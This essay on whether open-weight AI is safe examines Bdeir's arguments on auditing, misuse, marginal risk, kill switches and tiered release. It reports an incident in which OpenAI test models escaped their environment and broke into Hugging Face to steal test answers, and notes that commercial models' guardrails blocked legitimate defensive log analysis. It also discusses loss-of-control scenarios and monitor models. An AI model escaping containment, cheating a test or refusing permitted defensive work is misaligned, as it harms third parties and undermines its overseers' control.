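ROOST's work mostly helps platforms deal with what their users post. It is useful, but it doesn't let anyone examine a police force's AI. Some of it also isn't open to everyone. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) announces that Coop now works with an OpenAI classifier for spotting new images of child abuse. OpenAI gives the classifier only to approved organisations that can review and report what they find. The restriction seems sensible, since an abuser with a private copy could keep altering an image until the classifier no longer flagged it.

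### When nobody uses the access

Much of Bdeir's safety argument assumes that if outsiders can examine a system, they will. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) challenges this sort of assumption using ideas from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people in it. For example, a car with working brakes can still crash if its self-driving software applies them too late.

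Paris and Rismani imagine an organisation that builds a language model for a minority dialect and publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation under a licence that lets anyone change and share them. It hopes that local teachers and developers will adapt the model and gain some independence. But they may not have the money or training to do so. Local regulations may hinder them, or the wider AI community may hold all its discussions in other languages. Some people won't know that "open source" means they can download the model and change it. If a third party owns the training data, speakers of the dialect may be unable to have anything removed from it. A school that adapts the model may be unable to maintain it a few years later without the original developer.

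The case is fictional, so it shows how openness could fail but not how often it does. Real models also give some reason to worry. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none. Those standards are new, so some shortfall is to be expected, but publishing the weights hasn't been enough to bring about thorough testing.

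The best reply is that access is necessary but not sufficient. Paris and Rismani want people to assess whether openness achieves its purpose, not to reduce it. Whittaker, who doubts many claims for open AI, still says that openness "should be the floor". Outside security experts regularly check the code of Signal, the messaging service she runs, because people trust it with their lives. An obscure model for a small language probably won't attract that attention. Someone will have to pay for the scrutiny, as Current AI has started to do by funding audit tools.

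Bdeir can also say that outsiders can often repair a failure of this kind. A foundation can train local developers or pay for an audit of an open model without asking the company that made it. With a closed model, outsiders need the company's consent or a law that forces it to cooperate. For police and immigration systems, such a law may be more useful than open weights, because an inspector who can demand an agency's records can see the mistakes it made with real people.

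## Her answers on misuse and loss of control

Inspectors examine a system to find its faults, but other people will download a model to do harm. Critics of open weights say the developer cannot stop them once they have it.

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights. Every copy keeps working, whatever the company later learns about the model, and only users see what they ask it to do. Users can also remove the safeguards by leaving out any content safety filter and fine-tuning the model to refuse fewer dangerous requests.

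These critics worry most about biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a vast number of people. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a letter signed in June 2026 warned of this danger and called for more safeguards. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta.

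They also fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't reliably stop it. If a closed model starts behaving like this, its developer can at least try to shut it down everywhere at once, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on thousands of strangers' machines.

Bdeir doesn't appear to have addressed catastrophic misuse or AI takeover on her own. In her essay on hardware, she worries about secrecy and sealed products, and her examples on the MIT Solve podcast are biased or faulty systems. Her answers on misuse and loss of control therefore come from the joint statement and the safety proceedings, which she co-wrote.

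### What a release adds

The joint statement's concession that people can abuse open models, as they can closed ones, is more candid than some advocacy for open AI. The investor Martin Casado, for example, warned in a statement to the US Senate that "doomsday predictions" could cause panic, and he contrasted "unsubstantiated fears" with immediate problems such as cybersecurity.

The point about closed models is true, but it doesn't settle whether to publish a particular model. That depends on the model's marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 would-be fraudsters succeed each year using search engines, older open models and closed chatbots, and a new open model raises the number to 23. The release is responsible for the three additional successes, not all 23, and the fact that closed chatbots also help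 fraudsters doesn't excuse it.

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote the safety proceedings, has worked on a framework for assessing the risks of open models. In TWIML AI's *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor*, he applies it to biological weapons and to fake sexual images of real people. The images already have victims, so researchers can study how people made them, but for a biological attack that hasn't happened, they have to test whether a model helps people more than a library or search engine would.

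Judging releases by marginal risk can mislead when there are many of them, because each model becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next. Ten releases that each add three successful fraudsters add 30 in total, though none looks alarming by itself. In *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, an episode of Hear This Idea, the host asks Seger, a technology policy specialist at the think tank Demos, when the harms of opening a model would seriously outweigh the benefits, and whether anyone could predict that point before reaching it. Since nobody can recall an openly released model, learning the answer from experience could cause great harm.

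### How far behind open models are

The marginal risk of a new open model also depends on how it compares with the closed models people can already use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

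Some of these figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the difference.

Even ten months isn't long. A laboratory that refuses to publish a model probably only delays the day when anyone can download something as capable. This supports Bdeir's case, because it means permanent secrecy isn't a realistic option. But a few months are still valuable if defenders use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equivalent, and a laboratory that immediately publishes its best model gives up that time.

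### The comparison with computer security

CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, is the source of François and colleagues' comparison with published security tools. Programmers use these tools to find weaknesses in software, and criminals use them to exploit those weaknesses. CISA argues, in part, that attackers will often get the tools anyway, though it acknowledges that it can't foresee every use of AI.

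Nobody can recall a published security tool or released model weights, so the inability to recall weights doesn't by itself undermine this comparison. The precedent works because people can fix the software flaw that a tool exploits. Once users install the fix, the tool is still available but has much less to attack.

A capable model is harder to make obsolete, because it can look for new flaws after people fix the old ones. But defenders can run the same model on their own code, and they may have the advantage if they can make and distribute repairs quickly. So the comparison still holds for cybersecurity, though less strongly. It is a poor guide to biological weapons, because developing a vaccine and getting it to billions of people takes far longer than updating a browser.

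Mozilla, where Bdeir then worked, took up a related argument in March 2024. In a post about a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating open models, Mozilla (2024) said it would also challenge claims about "unknown unknown" security risks. Governments can't regulate every danger someone can imagine. But a mistaken release can't be undone the way a legislature can repeal a mistaken restriction, so uncertainty should make a developer more careful about publishing a model that is much more capable than anything already available.

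### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 is better evidence than any analogy. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to steal the test's answers.

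Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI tools before it knew who was responsible. Its staff then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the models' guardrails blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, so no stolen passwords or attack data had to leave the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

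The breach shows that a model can act outside the company that built it even when its weights are secret. OpenAI itself had reduced its prototype's safeguards, and no outsider had downloaded the model or removed them. The breach illustrates well the joint statement's point that closed AI is dangerous too. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the breach the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

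The episode doesn't show that OpenAI should have published the models. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its researchers' access to it. It couldn't have done this to copies on other people's computers. OpenAI can also help defenders without publishing weights, and it later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams access to its models for defensive work. But that access came after the emergency and depended on OpenAI's approval, so having an open model ready was an advantage. Hugging Face itself says the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

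Three months later, a study showed that a newer version of the model that had helped Hugging Face could also be used for attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its open code, so an attacker can learn about a flaw from its fix while users wait for the update. The defenders' advantage depends on how quickly users get the update, and models like GLM 5.3 leave less time to deliver it.

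### How much a kill switch controls

Some American politicians responded to the breach by trying to make AI easier to stop. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026 that would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. A developer could throttle a model running on its own servers, but not a copy that someone has already downloaded.

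Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks people overestimate the power to revoke access, even for closed models. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he argues that this power comes from a laboratory's contract with its customers, not from the model itself. It therefore applies only to those customers, and he says the people Amodei fears were never among them. Krikorian made this argument after Bdeir had left Mozilla, and it shouldn't be attributed to her.

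Krikorian is right that no American laboratory can switch off a Chinese model. But some people who want to do harm are surely customers of AI companies. Someone with little technical skill may well start with a famous chatbot, whose owner can notice the requests and close the account. Krikorian also points out that some two million open models are already on Hugging Face. That makes it less useful to restrict another model of the same ability, but it doesn't show that a much more capable one would be safe to release. Critics worry because nobody can withdraw the models already released.

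### Safety outside the model

After the breach, Columbia IGP repeated the argument that safety belongs to the whole system. This is persuasive for accidents like the false entries in patients' records. But someone who wants to do harm also controls the system and has no reason to include safeguards.

In Krikorian's example, two developers use the same open model, one for a nurse-advice line and the other for scam calls. The nurse line's developer will want safeguards, but the useful protections against the scammer are ones he doesn't control, such as a bank that holds a suspicious payment. A bank can do this whichever model wrote the script, so scams are a fairly good case for defending society instead of restricting models. A biological attack leaves fewer chances to intervene, and failure would do far more harm.

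François and colleagues also argue that the debate focuses on malicious people and neglects casual abuse, unsuitable deployments and mistakes by well-meaning developers. They say these account for many of today's most pressing risks. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that catastrophic misuse deserves less attention. If careless deployments seriously harmed 10,000 people a year, and an attack that would harm 10 million had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected number of victims would be the same. Nobody knows the real probability of such an attack, so we can't use either danger to dismiss the other.

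### What the safety proceedings leave out

The proceedings acknowledge their limits. They are written mainly for people who build products on models that someone else has trained. On deliberate misuse, they focus on "low-capability users" and leave attacks by skilled, determined adversaries, such as tampering with training data or planting hidden behaviour in a model, for separate discussion.

They also excluded pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from its main collection of data, except for removing images of child abuse from that data. This scope makes sense for a hospital or school, which can't retrain a model from the beginning, but it leaves a serious gap in a defence of open weights. If a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, the model may never learn it, and a user can't restore that knowledge just by leaving out a filter. The user might still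 be able to teach it to the model, but would have to find the material first.

Finally, they left out alignment methods, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, on the grounds that most of these methods aren't specific to safety. They do list one technique for making safeguards harder to remove from open weights in their tables, but they don't assess how well it works.

The authors planned further workshops on the subjects they had left out. Their conclusion that openness can enhance safety mostly concerns accidents and unskilled misuse, so someone could accept it and still want the most dangerous models to stay closed.

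### Agents with harmless steps and agents with goals

The proceedings' section on agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, is mainly about harmless steps that become harmful in combination. For example, a banking agent might be allowed to check balances, save payment details and schedule payments. Each ability is reasonable on its own, but together they could let the agent move a large sum without triggering the checks on any single payment.

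François and colleagues therefore want safeguards that examine the whole sequence of actions, perhaps with a second model monitoring the first. They acknowledge that requiring an agent to get permission before every important action makes it safer but less useful, and that a filter with too many false alarms can make it useless for some jobs.

The proceedings give the example of an agent that books a hotel in an unsafe neighbourhood late at night, but people who worry about loss of control have a different problem in mind. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast starts with a hotel-booking agent too, then imagines companies giving agents much bigger goals, such as curing cancer. Such an agent might pursue its goal in ways that people don't want and become their adversary. The proceedings mention "goal misalignment" as something to test agents for, and an appendix summarises an international report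 in which loss of human control was considered possible but its likelihood was disputed. The proceedings don't explain how to stop an agent that is working against its operators.

OpenAI's runaway test involved elements of both problems. The models were pursuing the goal they had been given, a good score, but took steps that OpenAI hadn't intended. A second model monitoring those steps might have flagged them earlier, but it wouldn't have removed the tendency to cheat. It also would have helped only if OpenAI had left it on, and OpenAI had deliberately disabled its deployment safeguards for the test.

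### Where she stands among the frontier labs

Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open source AI was on a "very dangerous path", according to Krikorian. His current position is less clear. The June 2026 letter he signed shows that he still fears biological misuse, but it doesn't commit him to banning open weights. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticises him for omitting open models from an essay on AI's dangers, and argues that they would probably undermine most or all of the defences he proposes there.

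Bdeir disagrees with Amodei's 2023 position, but not with everyone at the leading companies. Will Hawkins of Google DeepMind and Joseph Spisak of Meta co-wrote the safety proceedings. Hassabis and Wang, of the same two companies, signed the letter about biological weapons. Wanting shared safety tools is compatible with wanting strict limits on a few very dangerous models.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which developers decide how open to make a model according to its demonstrated safety and the risks of its intended setting. They would share capable models under suitable conditions and restrict access where there was a credible threat of misuse. The joint statement is compatible with this approach, since Mozilla records that the statement's signatories had different views on how to manage and release open source AI.

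Much of Bdeir's programme could continue under such a scheme. Speech datasets for neglected languages add little to anyone's ability to build a weapon, and Alpha Chat doesn't need a frontier model. Independent auditors could examine a restricted model under supervision, if its developer or the law allowed it.

Tiered release conflicts more directly with her appeal to sovereignty. Bdeir offers governments AI that no foreign company can take away. Downloaded weights can fulfill that promise because they can't be recalled, which is also what critics fear about them. A ministry's copy would keep working even if Washington wanted it switched off or researchers discovered that it could help someone make a weapon. A government could accept limits on the most dangerous models and still run less capable ones independently. But it would then have to trust whoever decides which models are too dangerous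 to share, and Bdeir has good reason not to want the leading laboratories to decide alone.
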